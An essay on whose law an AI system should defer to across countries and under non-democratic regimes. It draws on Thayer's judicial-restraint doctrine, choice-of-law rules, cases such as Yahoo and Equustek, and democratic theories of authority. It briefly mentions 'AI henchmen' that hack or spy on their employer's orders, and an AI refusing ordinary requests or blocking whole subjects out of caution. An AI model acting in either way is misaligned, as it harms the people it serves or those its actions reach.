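# Whose enacted law an AI should defer to across jurisdictions and non-democratic regimes

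## What it means for an AI to defer to enacted law

AI systems answer people in almost every country, and the laws of those countries often conflict. Some states pay for abortions while others jail the doctors who perform them, and some prosecute same-sex couples while others let them marry. Developers, the companies that train AI models, therefore have to decide how much weight a model's answers should give to enacted law, meaning the statutes, decrees and regulations made by a body with legal power, and whether to give it less weight where the lawmakers were not elected. Recent work has begun to address the general problem. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the question of why AI agents should obey the law at all, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) leaves open whether they should follow unjust laws.

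Four requests that would be ordinary if sent from Amsterdam raise difficulties when sent from places with different laws. A woman in Texas, which prohibits nearly all abortions, asks a chatbot how to get abortion pills. A student in Pakistan, where blasphemy can carry a death sentence, asks for the main criticisms of a religious text. Two men travelling in the United Arab Emirates, which does not recognise marriage between men, ask for help planning their wedding. A user in Shanghai asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Chinese censors keep this subject off the country's internet.

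### Five things an AI can do with a law

It is tempting to ask of each request whether the AI should "defer to local law", and to expect a yes or a no. But an AI can do at least five different things with a law. For the woman in Texas they come out like this:

- Report the law. The AI tells her that Texas bans nearly all abortions, and that the penalties fall on people who perform them or supply the drugs and not on the pregnant woman.
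- Warn her about it. The AI adds that a friend who orders the pills for her could face a lawsuit.
- Withhold information because of it. The AI leaves out how the drugs work, or which states allow them, on the ground that Texas does not.
- Refuse to assist an act the law forbids. The AI answers her questions but will not arrange a shipment of pills to a Texas address.
- Adopt the law's moral verdict. The AI tells her that abortion is wrong, because Texas has banned it.

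An AI can do some of these without the others. It could tell the woman what Texas prohibits, warn her about the risk to her friend, and decline to arrange the shipment, but still explain how the drugs work and where they are legal. It could do all this without offering an opinion on whether she should take them. Many lawyers would handle a client in roughly this way.

An AI can report a law accurately without deferring to it, just as a historian can report a slave code. Warning a user about legal danger doesn't require deference either, because the warning serves the user and would be just as useful if the danger came from a gang instead of a prosecutor.

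Withholding information about the pills is harder to justify than refusing to arrange the shipment. The woman could use the same information for things that Texas does not forbid, such as travelling to New Mexico, where abortion is legal, or deciding how to vote. A ban on supplying the pills is a reason not to tell her about them only if the state also forbids the telling, or if telling counts as helping. Pakistan and China do forbid certain words, so an AI that writes out the criticisms for the student may be doing what the state punishes. The case of the couple in the Emirates is less clear. If they mean to marry in Lisbon, it is hard to name any forbidden act that the AI would be assisting.

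Adopting a law's moral verdict is the furthest an AI could go, and deference does not require it. A tax official who thinks a tax is foolish but collects it because parliament passed it is still deferring. If the official instead concluded that the tax must be wise because parliament passed it, they would no longer be judging the tax at all.

### Deference and compliance

Deference here means treating the fact that a lawmaker enacted a rule as a reason to set aside one's own judgement of the rule's merits. Compliance means only doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Path of the Law* that to know what the law is, one should look at it as a "bad man" who "cares only for the material consequences". The bad man complies but never defers. He keeps every rule whose penalty outweighs what he would gain by breaking it, and he does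 not treat a lawmaker's considered decision as a reason to obey.

A company can treat the law as the bad man does, complying only to avoid penalties. It may block an answer in one country because the regulator there can fine it, arrest its staff or shut it out of the market. From outside, such a refusal looks exactly like one made out of deference. One can tell the two apart by imagining different facts. If there were no penalty, the bad man would have no reason to comply, but the deferring official would still do so. There can also be a threat without an enacted law, as when a militia that controls a town threatens the company's local employees. The company may well obey, but there is no lawmaker to defer to.

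An AI's "own judgement" is the answer the model would have given, under its training and its developer's rules, if no local law had borne on the question. People at the developer mostly decide to defer, and the model carries out that decision. This matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run anywhere. A government can fine the developer, but it can do little to a copy running on a student's laptop in Lahore. If that copy should still give weight to Pakistani law, fear of penalties is a poor explanation of why. Proposals for law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, also need a reason that doesn't depend on penalties.

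Who wrote a law matters only if an AI defers to it, which means treating the law as a reason to act apart from the penalties for breaking it. A fine costs the same whether a junta or a parliament imposes it. China, for example, requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values. That rule can fully explain why a chatbot in Shanghai says nothing about the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989, but the explanation doesn't settle whether the rule gives anyone a reason, apart from the penalties, to keep the chatbot silent.

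### Thayer's rule of clear mistake

American lawyers have argued for two centuries over a similar problem. Their courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution, and lawyers disagree about how sure a judge must be of the conflict before doing so. The best-known answer is James Bradley Thayer's *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893), which argued that a court may disregard a statute only if the legislature has made a mistake "so clear that it is not open to rational question". A judge who concludes that a law is unconstitutional may therefore still be bound to uphold it.

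Thayer, a Harvard professor, drew the rule from his expertise in evidence and juries. Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, reconstruct its origin from his barely legible lecture notes. In 1883 he visited England while the courts there were hearing Belt v. Lawes, a libel suit over whether a sculptor had made his own sculptures. One of the appeal judges explained that a court reviewing a jury's verdict should ask whether there is room for a reasonable difference of opinion, not whether it would have reached the same verdict. Thayer applied the same test to statutes.

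Webb (2024), in *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint*, identifies three rules in the doctrine. Courts presume that a law is valid, strike it down only for a plain violation, and require that the violation be shown beyond reasonable doubt. Thayer maintained that he was restating old practice. Webb finds that the Supreme Court and the state supreme courts had come to accept these rules by the end of the nineteenth century, but Calabresi (2019), in *Originalism and James Bradley Thayer*, thinks Thayer got the history wrong. Thayer's reasons for the rule can be judged without settling this historical dispute.

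Some of Thayer's reasons for deferring to legislatures concern whose job it is to interpret the constitution. A legislature must decide that the constitution permits a law before passing it, and since most laws never come before a court, the legislature's reading is often the only one. The constitution gives it that task, and Thayer argued that a body with so large a task is owed respect for how it performs it. He also thought that constitutions leave a great deal open to reasonable disagreement and don't force a single reading on the legislature, so "whatever choice is rational is constitutional".

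Thayer's other reasons are about voters. In *John Marshall*, his short 1901 life of the chief justice, he complained that when judges correct a bad law, "the correction of legislative mistakes comes from the outside", and the people lose practice in arguing the question out and correcting their own errors. Legislators get used to leaving the constitution to the courts, and voters get careless about whom they elect. He granted that the Supreme Court would have saved the country some trouble by striking down the paper-money laws of the Civil War era, but he thought the public argument that followed was worth more than the harm. If the court keeps to its own job, voters can see who is to blame for a bad law and punish them.

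Daniel Webster raised an objection to this before the Massachusetts courts in 1829, in a case about a bridge charter. Legislators might doubt that a bill is constitutional but pass it anyway, expecting judges to settle the question. If the judges then uphold it because its invalidity is only doubtful, nobody has decided whether it is constitutional. The court replied that it had to presume the legislature had done its duty. Thayer's fuller answer was that legislators who shirk will go on shirking for as long as courts rescue them. This is plausible, but it relies entirely on voters noticing.

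### What the rule takes for granted

First, the rule relies on voters. Thayer wanted judges to defer to a legislature he called the "majestic representative of the people", and he argued for letting it make mistakes because the people would learn from them. The rule also assumes a single constitution that the legislature and the court have both sworn to uphold, so they share a standard for what counts as a mistake about it. Finally, it assumes that the court and the legislature are equal (in legal terms, "coordinate") departments of one country's government.

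Thayer himself recognized that the last assumption fails when a federal court tests a state's law against the national constitution, because the state legislature is not the court's equal. The court then speaks for the higher government and, in the passage that Moyn and Stern quote, must give the national constitution "nothing less than its just and true interpretation". The clear-mistake rule therefore no longer applies. In 1901 Thayer observed that the written constitutions of Europe drew the same line, letting courts disregard the laws of local states but not those of a coordinate legislature.

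The most serious charge against Thayer depends partly on how much this limit matters. Calabresi blames deference of Thayer's kind for some of the Supreme Court's worst decisions, among them Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), which allowed racial segregation on trains, Buck v. Bell (1927), which allowed forced sterilisation, and Korematsu v. United States (1944), which allowed the internment of Japanese Americans. But Plessy concerned a Louisiana law and Buck a Virginia law, and on Thayer's own account a federal court owed neither state this deference. Only Korematsu clearly falls under his rule. Calabresi considers the limit slight, and he has some evidence, since Thayer also praised the Supreme Court for leaving alone an Illinois law on grain-storage charges. Moyn and Stern also show that Thayer wavered, lamenting by 1901 that federal courts were "reviewing the most ordinary legislation of the states".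 Still, what Thayer wrote in 1893 is hard to read as setting only a slight limit.

Voters elected the state legislatures just as they elected Congress, yet Thayer denied those legislatures deference in federal court, so election was not enough to earn it. Nor, it seems, did he require that the people living under a law have a say in it. He opposed the American acquisition of Spain's island colonies in 1898 but, as Moyn and Stern note, accepted that Congress could constitutionally govern them, even though the islanders had no vote for Congress. He thought that if empire was to stop, American voters would have to stop it, which meant that the islanders would live with those voters' mistakes while the voters learned from them. His position is a clear example of deferring to a law without adopting the moral judgment behind it.

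### Where an AI stands differently

Most of these assumptions fail when the rule is applied to a chatbot with users in Texas, Pakistan, the Emirates and China. Texans elect their legislature, but nobody can vote out the people who make the law in China or the Emirates, so the argument that a public will learn from its lawmakers' errors and replace them does not apply there.

The missing constitution may be the larger problem. A law can be clearly mistaken only by some standard, and no text stands above the laws of all four places that their lawmakers and the AI's developer have agreed to. The AI could measure each law against that country's own constitution, but then a private company's product would be acting as an unappointed constitutional court in dozens of countries. Or it could measure each law against morality and defer unless the law is clearly wrong. Some such rule may be right,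 but it isn't Thayer's and needs its own defence, because his judges set aside their reading of a legal text, whereas the AI would be setting aside a view about whether the law is any good.

An AI is not a branch of any government, so it has no mandate to second-guess a legislature, but it also doesn't owe one the respect that equal branches owe each other. It can't strike down a law either. The Texas ban stays in force whatever a chatbot tells the woman in Texas, so a single answer takes far less power away from lawmakers than a court ruling does. That difference is less reassuring when the chatbot is answering many millions of users.

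One of Thayer's reasons for deference works against some of what people might ask for in its name. He wanted judges to stand back so that citizens would argue about their laws. An AI that hides criticisms of a religious text from the student in Pakistan, or the killings of 1989 from the user in Shanghai, deprives them of some of what they would need to argue. At most, his reasoning supports leaving a law in place for the public to debate, not withholding information relevant to that debate.

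Finally, Thayer's judge always knew which legislature to defer to, because it belonged to the same government as the court. But if the two men in the Emirates are Dutch citizens using an American company's model through an app sold by a Singaporean firm, lawmakers in four countries have some claim to govern the answer.

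## Which country's or state's law applies to an AI's answer

Suppose the two men live in Amsterdam and want to marry there. While on holiday in Dubai, they open the Singaporean firm's app and ask for help with the venue, the paperwork and the guest list. The American company's model runs on servers in Ireland. Anyone who thinks the AI should defer to the law has to say whether they mean the law of the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, the United States or Ireland.

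Courts have long handled cases like this by asking separately which court may hear a dispute and whose law that court should use, because a Dutch judge can hear a case and decide it under Emirati law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats drawing this distinction as a requirement for any legal AI. A chatbot doesn't hear cases, so its developer mainly needs the rules for deciding whose law governs, which lawyers call choice of law.

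### The facts that tie a request to a place

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a case to a jurisdiction. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists several for AI systems: where the system operates, and where its servers, developer, deployer, user and the people it affects are located. The deployer is the company that offers the model to users, here the Singaporean firm. The list should also include the users' nationality, their home, and the place where they will do what they are asking about.

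| Connecting factor | In this case | Answer it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Where the users are | Dubai | Unclear: the Emirates do not recognise the marriage, but the wedding is elsewhere |
| Users' nationality | Dutch | Help: Dutch law lets two men marry |
| Users' home | Amsterdam | Help, for the same reason |
| Where the servers are | Ireland | Help: Irish law allows the marriage |
| Where the developer is based | United States | Help: American law allows the marriage |
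| Where the deployer is based | Singapore | Probably help: Singapore does not recognise the marriage, but planning one abroad is another matter |
| Where the act will happen | Amsterdam | Help |
| Who is affected | The couple, their guests, a Dutch venue | Help |

Seven of the eight rows favour helping, but four of those seven are the Netherlands under different descriptions, so the count is weak evidence. Small changes to the facts would also make some matching rows give different answers. If the men were Emirati citizens who had settled in Amsterdam, the law of their nationality would give a different answer from the law of their home. The law of a person's nationality would still apply when they go abroad. That suits a Dutch tourist, but a Pakistani student who has moved to Leeds would still have Pakistan's blasphemy law applied to his questions.

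The location of the servers is the weakest factor. A company chooses it for reasons such as tax and the price of electricity, and can move a request from one data centre to another. Users don't know which one handles their request.

"Where the act will happen" is ambiguous because the act could be the AI's reply or something the user does afterward. When someone asks for help with a wedding or a shipment of pills, the relevant law mostly governs what the user will do later. For the student in Pakistan, the relevant act is the reply, which he receives in Pakistan.

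### How courts choose among the factors

American judges have argued a great deal about how to choose which state's law applies, because the fifty states have different laws and people often cross state lines. Their older rule used the law of the place where the act happened or, for injuries, the place of the last event needed to make someone liable. In Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll (1892), railway workers in Alabama failed to inspect a link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman who was from Alabama and worked for an Alabama company. He could have recovered damages under Alabama law but not under Mississippi law. Alabama's supreme court applied Mississippi law because the injury happened there.

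This rule quickly gives Dutch law as the answer for the wedding, but it is not much use for the reply. The model writes the text in Ireland, and the last event is the men reading it in Dubai. The rule gives no reason why either place should matter to a wedding in Amsterdam.

Brainerd Currie, an American law professor, attacked the rule in the late 1950s for applying states' laws to people those states had no reason to care about. He proposed asking what policy each law serves and whether the state has an interest in applying that policy to the people in the case. Babcock v. Jackson (1963) shows how this can change the result. A couple from New York took a friend for a drive and crashed in Ontario, where a statute barred guest passengers from suing the driver. New York's highest court let the friend sue, reasoning that Ontario had passed the statute to protect its own drivers and insurers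 from fraudulent claims and had no stake in a dispute among New Yorkers.

Under Currie's approach, the wedding may raise no conflict. If the Emirates' marriage law exists to shape families in the Emirates, two Dutchmen marrying in Amsterdam fall outside its purpose. But if Emirati officials also want to keep discussion of such weddings off phones in Dubai, they have an interest in the reply itself, and the conflict with the Netherlands is real. Currie thought a court facing a real conflict should apply its own state's law, because judges should not rank one government's policies above another's. An AI isn't any state's court, so it can't follow that advice. The nearest equivalent is to apply the developer's home law.

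The Second Restatement, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1971, has judges look for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the issue. They consider, among other things, the policies of the states involved, what the parties could fairly expect and how predictable the result is. They weigh each connection to a state by its importance to the issue instead of counting connections, and they may apply different laws to different issues in one case. Applying different laws suits the couple well, because Dutch law can govern the wedding while Emirati law governs what they do in Dubai. An AI could therefore book the venue and also warn them to be careful about what they show in public until they fly home.

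Critics usually complain that the Second Restatement gives judges so many factors to consider that they can defend almost any result. A judge with one case and several months to decide it can manage with such a flexible test, but a developer has to decide in advance which law applies to millions of replies.

Comity is the respect that one country's courts show to another country's laws and judgments. In Hilton v. Guyot (1895), the US Supreme Court described it as less than an absolute obligation but more than "mere courtesy and good will". Comity gives an American company some reason to take Emirati law seriously within the Emirates. By the same reasoning, the Emirates should leave weddings in Amsterdam to Dutch law. Courts can still refuse to apply a foreign law that offends their own fundamental principles, under what is called the public policy exception.

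Judges developed these methods for private disputes over crashes, contracts and marriages. They don't use them for criminal or censorship laws, which include many of the rules about what an AI may say. A court applies only its own country's criminal law and doesn't enforce another country's. Two or three states can therefore punish the same reply, and no judge will choose one law for the developer to follow. A court can, however, limit how far its own orders reach.

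### How far an order to an online service reaches

In 2000 French anti-racist and Jewish student groups took Yahoo to court because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French criminal law prohibits exhibiting such items in public. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) rejected Yahoo's argument that its servers and most of its customers were in the United States. The display in France broke French law, the harm to the plaintiffs was in France, and Yahoo evidently knew it had French visitors, because it showed them advertisements in French. The judge held that this established "a connecting link with France".

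The order required Yahoo to keep the items from people in France, and Yahoo objected that it could not tell who they were. The court's panel of experts, which included the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users by their internet addresses. Many of the others used multinational providers such as AOL, whose customers in France appeared to be in Virginia. Some people hid their addresses on purpose. The panel considered asking visitors whose location was uncertain to declare their nationality, and the cruder measure of refusing any search from a French user that contained the word "Nazi". The court gave Yahoo three months to comply, according to *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, a summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

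Yahoo then sued in California. According to case files kept by EFF, an American digital-rights group, a federal court refused in 2001 to enforce the French order against speech that is legal in the United States. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2004 because the lower court had no jurisdiction over the French groups. By then Yahoo had already banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the French order was the reason.

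Canada's courts went further in Google v. Equustek. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused the distributor Datalink of relabelling Equustek's product and using its trade secrets to build a competing one. Datalink ignored several court orders and kept selling online, mostly to buyers outside Canada. Google offered to remove results only from its Canadian site, but in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove Datalink's websites from Google's results worldwide. Justice Abella, for the majority, reasoned that an order limited to Google's Canadian site would let foreign buyers keep buying, and that even Canadians could easily find the sites in other ways.

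Google objected that a worldwide order violates comity, since another country might not have granted it or might even forbid compliance. The majority called this "theoretical". Google had conceded that most countries would probably treat selling pirated goods as wrong, and it could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order if it could show that obeying would break another country's law. Two judges dissented because they thought the order was final in effect although Equustek had not proved its claims at trial, that it would need constant supervision, and that nobody had shown it worked.

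The objection soon became less theoretical when a California court granted Google an injunction against enforcing the order. The court's grounds were that the order threatened free speech and, as Mondaq's *International Comity and the Internet Era* reports, interfered with the immunity that American law gives online services. Google took that ruling back to British Columbia and lost. According to MDWiki's *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*, the Canadian court held that the American injunction only prevented enforcement in American courts, so the order still stood in Canada.

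The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, faced the same question in 2019, in a case about the right of people in the EU to have certain links removed from searches for their names. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing such links only from its European sites. The court accepted that worldwide removal would protect people best, and that the EU's lawmakers could require it. But the court noted that many countries do not recognise the right, that the balance between privacy and access to information is likely to "vary significantly around the world", and that the lawmakers had struck that balance only for the EU. Google therefore had to remove the links from its versions for every EU member state, but not from its other versions. It also had to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people searching in the EU from reaching the links on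 those other versions.

However, under the judgment, EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either, so a national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards.

Whether other countries agree explains much of the difference between the Canadian and European rulings. SpicyIP's *Canada Throws a Google-y at Judicial Comity on the Internet* (2017) described the Canadian order as part of a growing trend towards giving one country's law global effect, but the majority's reasoning depended heavily on the subject being pirated goods, which most states object to. States do not agree in this way about blasphemy, abortion, same-sex marriage or the Tiananmen killings, so a court that followed the Canadian reasoning carefully would have little basis for a worldwide order about any of them.

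An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides where in the product to put a restriction. Training the model never to discuss a subject effectively removes that subject worldwide. A filter that applies only to users in one country is closer to what the European court required.

### Choice of law for AI in 2025 and 2026

No treaty yet sets whose law an AI agent should follow. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that writes choice-of-law treaties, is the obvious body to draft one. Its January 2026 report, *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*, proposes only to continue monitoring AI. The report also discusses a 2025 United Nations model law on automated contracting, which recognises contracts made by automated systems and attributes the systems' actions to a person or company. It leaves open which connecting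 factor should determine the applicable law when the contract names none.

Harm caused by AI is better covered, at least in Europe. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, notes that for Portugal and Germany the rules come mainly from EU instruments. The most important of these, the Rome II Regulation, generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, but it excludes defamation and privacy claims, which are among those a chatbot's words are most likely to provoke. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, points out that people can see a digital replica everywhere, so more than one country's law may apply to it. A chatbot's reply is easier to tie to one country's law, since it usually has only one reader.

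Legislatures that choose the connecting factor themselves tend to choose the user's location. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes two California statutes that work this way. One covers automated communications with people in California, and the other covers AI systems that are publicly accessible there and have more than a million monthly users. A company in London or Tokyo has to comply with each statute whose conditions it meets. Many legislatures can do this at once, so the same company can be subject to all of their laws.

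*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that a system could work out the jurisdiction from the user's location, account details and any contract that names a governing law, then look up that place's rules in a regularly updated database. The paper raises, but doesn't answer, the question of whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction counts.

### Three policies for an AI service

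A developer can't deliberate over which law applies to each reply, so it needs a general policy. The simplest options are to follow the law where the user is, the developer's home law everywhere, or the strictest law everywhere.

Following the user's local law does the least to impose one country's values on people in another. A restriction made for Pakistan applies only in Pakistan, which is roughly the result the European court reached for search results. But the rule is hard on travellers. If the AI treats the Emirates' refusal to recognise a marriage as a reason not to help plan one, a couple could get help with their wedding at Schiphol airport and lose it a few hours later in Dubai. The developer can avoid much of this problem by applying local law only to what happens locally, as the Second Restatement's issue-by-issue method would suggest.

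Users who hide their location are a smaller problem than they seem. A determined user will get round a local restriction, now with a virtual private network as with an anonymising site in 2000. But the European court accepted measures that seriously discourage people, and a developer can manage that. Unintended errors matter more. A Dutch employee in Rotterdam whose company routes its traffic through Dubai could get answers meant for users in the Emirates, much as AOL's French customers once appeared to be in Virginia.

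Local filters can also block far more than the law requires. During the French case, a Yahoo lawyer told reporters that a filter on the word "Hitler" would take down memorial sites for Holocaust survivors (World Socialist Web Site, 2000). Yahoo had an interest in making filters sound absurd, but the experts' own suggestion of blocking every search for "Nazi" would also have blocked too much. A language model is much better than a keyword filter at telling a memorial from a shop selling swastikas, but that helps only if the developer lets it make the distinction instead of blocking the whole subject to be safe.

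An AI that follows its developer's home law everywhere doesn't need to know where its users are, and the couple would get the same help in Dubai as in Amsterdam. But its answer to every disputed question would then depend on where the company has its headquarters. With an American developer this might look like a policy of free speech, but a Chinese developer with the same policy would apply Beijing's censorship of June 1989 to readers in Amsterdam, even though China's rules for generative AI are aimed at services offered to the public in China. An American company doesn't even have a single home law on abortion, since state laws differ. The policy also doesn't protect the woman in Texas or the student in Pakistan unless the AI warns them about the law they could be punished under.

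Applying the strictest law everywhere would block by far the most content, and it would also export the values of whichever government forbids the most. An AI that followed this rule would withhold criticism of religion from people in Paris because of a statute in Pakistan. A company worried about penalties may still be tempted by it, because the company would not need to locate users and would seem to break no rules.

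A policy of obeying the strictest law may be impossible to follow. Dutch law forbids businesses to refuse service to customers because they are gay, and California has a similar rule for businesses there. An app that plans weddings for mixed-sex couples but turns away two men may be discriminating illegally. Refusing to help the two men might satisfy an Emirati regulator but break Dutch law, so neither law is simply the stricter one. The policy works only when the relevant laws all forbid speech and none requires equal service.

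Open-weight models are a problem for all three policies. A copy on a laptop in Lahore may have no internet connection and no reliable indication of its location, so it can follow local law only if the person running it says where they are and leaves the restriction in place. The developer can train home law or the strictest law into the weights, but someone with the right skills can train it out. For these models, the realistic place to apply local law is the deployer, when there is one separate from the user, but a student running a private copy is both.

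Of the three, local law limited to local acts seems the best default, and choice of law handles the wedding well. It helps much less with the other requests. The student in Pakistan is a Pakistani citizen who lives there and will read the answer there. For him, and for the user in Shanghai, almost every factor except the developer's home and its servers points in each case to a single national government. Choosing among the factors therefore can't avoid the question of whether that government's law deserves deference.

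## Which reasons for deference depend on democratic enactment

How much weight an AI should give the laws of Pakistan or China depends on why it should defer to any law. Some of the usual reasons depend on elections, so they don't support deferring to a decree that voters had no way to stop. Others, such as the need for everyone to drive on the same side of the road, apply to a dictator's rules as well as a parliament's.

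### Two proposals for AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that carry out computer tasks on their own and loyally serve their user or employer, but only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would hack a rival or spy on a citizen on their employer's orders. They worry most about henchmen in government, because immunity rules shield officials from many lawsuits and the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent. They don't expect agents to obey every law equally strictly, and they care far more about murder and breaches of the constitution than about jaywalking.

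O'Keefe and colleagues start from the problem that an AI which does whatever its user intends will help users who intend harm. Developers usually respond by adding moral limits of their own choosing. O'Keefe and colleagues object that developers are a small and unrepresentative group. They cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. They would rather take the limits from law, which in a republic has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". An American bill needs approval from several bodies chosen by different electorates, and independent judges can then test it against the constitution. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise recommend law as "produced by our democratic system of governance".

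O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, restate the argument from legitimacy and list three other advantages of law over morality: people largely agree on which texts count as law, legal prohibitions are usually clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. None of these advantages depends on elections. The United Arab Emirates publishes its statutes and has courts to interpret them, so an AI could follow Emirati law for these reasons about as readily as Dutch law.

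*Law-Following AI* ends with ten open questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how strictly. None concerns laws made by unelected rulers, which is understandable because the paper is about the United States. Two footnotes come close to the problem, though. One quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that Kim Jong Un could use well-aligned AIs to crush dissent. Making those AIs follow the law would not help much, because Kim controls North Korea's law. The other quotes Thomas Paine's remark that "in absolute governments the King is law". A law-following agent under such a king would have to do what he ordered.

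O'Keefe had already encountered this objection in the comments on *Law-Following AI 3*, a post in an early series that introduced the idea. A reader pointed out that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis, and asked whose law an AI should follow when countries differ. O'Keefe agreed that both problems needed more work and suggested starting with AI that can interpret and apply any given legal system. Such an AI would be useful, but it could apply a tyrant's statutes as competently as any other government's.

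*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* uses law more broadly. Legal rules can prohibit an AI from doing certain things, methods of legal interpretation can help it apply vague instructions, and legal relationships, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, can serve as models for what an AI owes its users. Only the first use raises the question of who made the law. A developer could, for example, apply a judge's method for reading an ambiguous sentence to the company's own guidelines.

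The paper claims that legal rules have legitimacy "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law", and it treats obeying them as the minimum for good conduct. It says an AI should not comply with extremely unjust laws, such as those that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but gives a less definite answer about a tax that harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. It mentions but does not resolve the old dispute over whether people must obey an illegitimate lawmaker. That problem is separate from the problem of unjust laws, since an elected parliament can pass a cruel law, and food hygiene rules can be sensible even when a dictator makes them.

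Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that law is as good a substitute for values as its supporters suggest. Laws can lag behind social change, carry the biases of dominant groups and conflict from one country to the next. The paper also argues that an AI that follows only a law's wording will find loopholes, while one that follows its purpose has to make moral judgements, which bring back the values developers hoped to keep out. This last point is overstated, because a judge can work out what a parking rule is for without deciding whether it is a good rule. But Hernandez Delgado is right that law will not spare developers every moral choice. One such choice is whether an AI should follow an unelected government's law.

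### An equal say

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that courts should not override elected legislatures on questions of rights. His main reason is fairness. He imagines a citizen on the losing side of a vote who asks why a few hundred legislators should decide a question about her rights, and why the legislators who agreed with her did not get extra weight. The answer is that she had the same say as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and each legislator's vote counted equally. Judges also decide by majority vote when they disagree, but they can't give her the same answer because she had no comparable say in choosing them.

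If this argument works against judges, it works at least as well against an AI company. Judges hold office under a constitution that the public can amend, but a voter who dislikes a company's view of abortion can do little except use another product. The argument also gives a reason for deference in the strict sense, because Waldron does not assume that the legislature's laws are good. He expects some to be unjust and people to disagree about which.

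Waldron's argument makes four assumptions about a society. It has democratic institutions in reasonably good order, including a legislature that all adults can vote for. It has independent courts in similar order. Most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights. And they disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights require. Waldron writes that the argument may not hold if any of these assumptions fails. Hutchinson (2009), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, quotes Waldron's conclusion, which covers only "reasonably democratic societies".

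The assumptions are demanding. Waldron suspects that New Zealand, whose parliament has only one chamber, may fall outside the argument, and he calls the way American states draw their electoral districts disgraceful. In a footnote he understandably sets non-democratic societies aside altogether. If the user in Shanghai asked why the people who banned discussion of June 1989 should decide what she can read, nobody could tell her that her vote had counted as much as theirs.

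Even in a democracy, a fair procedure may not be enough to justify deference. Waldron finds the arguments about whether courts or legislatures reach better results inconclusive, so he decides between them on procedural fairness. *In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that anyone committed to individual rights must also show that better results from courts would not outweigh the loss in fairness. The same objection applies to an AI's deference. A fair vote is a weighty reason to respect the Texas abortion law, but someone who thinks the law gravely wrong could accept that reason and still think it outweighed.

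Thomas Christiano gives a reason for deference that applies only to democratically enacted law. His article *The authority of democracy* (2004) starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally and that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. People disagree about justice, know their own interests better than other people's, and tend to favour their own. If one group imposed its view of justice on everyone else, the rest would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. Giving everyone an equal say in making the law avoids this. On this view, someone who ignores a democratic law because they think they know better is treating their own judgement as worth more than their fellow citizens'.

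A majority can't use this argument to justify taking away the equality it rests on. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano explains that the same principle is the basis for both democracy's authority and its limits. Ten (2011) says in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that this principle also supports liberal rights, including freedom of conscience and association. If a majority voted to disenfranchise a minority or forbid its religion, the minority would have no duty to obey that decision. On Christiano's account, Pakistan's blasphemy law would therefore have a doubtful claim to obedience even if a perfectly fair parliament had passed it.

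Christiano's argument explains what citizens owe one another, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot. An American company is not a citizen of anywhere, and the couple on holiday have no vote in Dubai. The argument can give an AI reason to defer only through the people the AI affects or acts for. A Texan who helps to ship banned pills arguably wrongs the other Texans whose votes produced the ban, and an AI that arranges the shipment takes part in that wrong. It is much harder to say whom the AI wrongs by explaining how the pills work, because an equal say gives Texans a claim that others not help to defeat their law in Texas, but not a claim to keep one another ignorant.

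### Collective judgement

Voters might also deserve deference because they are likely to be right. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person has a 55% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The chance of exactly k correct votes is C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Summing this from k = 51 to 101 gives the majority about an 84% chance of being right. With 1,001 voters, the chance is above 99%.

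Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

| Group | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 3 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | 57% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| 101 voters who all copy one leader, who is right 55% of the time | 55% |
| 101 voters in five blocs of about 20, each bloc copying its own leader | 59% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
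| 7 independent officials, each right 70% of the time | 87% |

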